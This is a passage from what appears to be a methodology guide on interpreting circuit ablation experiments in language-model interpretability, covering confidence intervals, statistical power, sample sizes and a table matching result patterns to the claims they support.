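The intervals from both tests include zero. But the test with 9 prompts is also compatible with the ablation cutting the probability of the right answer by almost a third, so it would be wrong to report from it that the model does not need the circuit. The test with 100 prompts rules out an effect that large.

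To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher must first define "negligible", before running the test. If drops below 0.2 nats do not matter, the test with 100 prompts supports the claim because its whole interval lies below 0.2, but the test with 9 prompts does not. If the limit were 0.1 nats, neither test would support the claim.

A test with few prompts is also likely to miss a real effect. If the true drop is 0.2 nats, the interval has about a 22% chance of excluding zero with 9 prompts and about a 98% chance with 100. Three independent teams with 9 prompts each would all miss the effect nearly half the time, and could easily present their agreement as confirmation that it does not exist.

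The margin of ±0.33 is slightly too narrow because it is calculated as if the spread of 0.5 nats were known. If the researcher estimates the spread from the same 9 prompts, the multiplier should be 2.31 instead of 1.96, and the margin grows to ±0.38. Shared templates widen the margin much more. In the earlier example of 100 prompts from ten templates, it would be about ±0.23 instead of ±0.10, and adding prompts from the same templates would barely reduce it.

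The interval's margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of ±0.05 would take about 385 independent prompts. A researcher can estimate the spread on the discovery set and use it to choose a sample size before running the held-out test.

Even a precise null result applies only to the ablation and prompts the researcher used. The average effect could be zero because the ablation hurts performance on some templates and improves it on others.

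### From results to claims

In the table, "necessary" means that ablating the circuit lowers performance by more than the margin fixed in advance. The intervals are narrow enough to support each row's description unless the row mentions an inconclusive result.

| Pattern of results | Claim that it permits |
|---|---|
| A probe or attention pattern predicts the behaviour on new data | The activations contain information that predicts the behaviour |
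| The path has an influence on the discovery set, with no other test | Changing the signal on this path changes the output on these prompts |
| The path keeps its influence on held-out prompts, but nobody has tested necessity | The path can influence the behaviour on this kind of prompt |
| Steering changes the behaviour on held-out prompts, but ablation does not | Researchers can control the behaviour from this site |
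| The isolated circuit performs the held-out task, but the model also performs it without the circuit | The circuit is sufficient, and the model has another route |
| The behaviour survives the loss of the circuit or its backup, but fails without both, and matched joint ablations do much less damage | The circuit and the backup are jointly necessary |
| Ablating the circuit breaks the behaviour, but matched controls do similar damage | The behaviour is sensitive to ablations of this kind |
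| The circuit does more damage than matched controls, but harms other tasks equally | The behaviour needs these components, which also serve other tasks |
| The circuit is necessary on the discovery templates, but not on new ones | The circuit is necessary for the discovery templates, pending a test on fresh prompts from them |
| The circuit is necessary on new templates, exceeds matched controls and largely spares other tasks | The model relies on this circuit for the behaviour across the tested range, under the stated ablation |
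| All of the previous row, and the isolated circuit also performs the task | The circuit is necessary and sufficient across the tested range |
| All of the previous row, and tests of each component's proposed role succeed | The circuit produces the behaviour in the way described, across the tested range |
| The necessity interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter | Necessity is not established, and neither is its absence |
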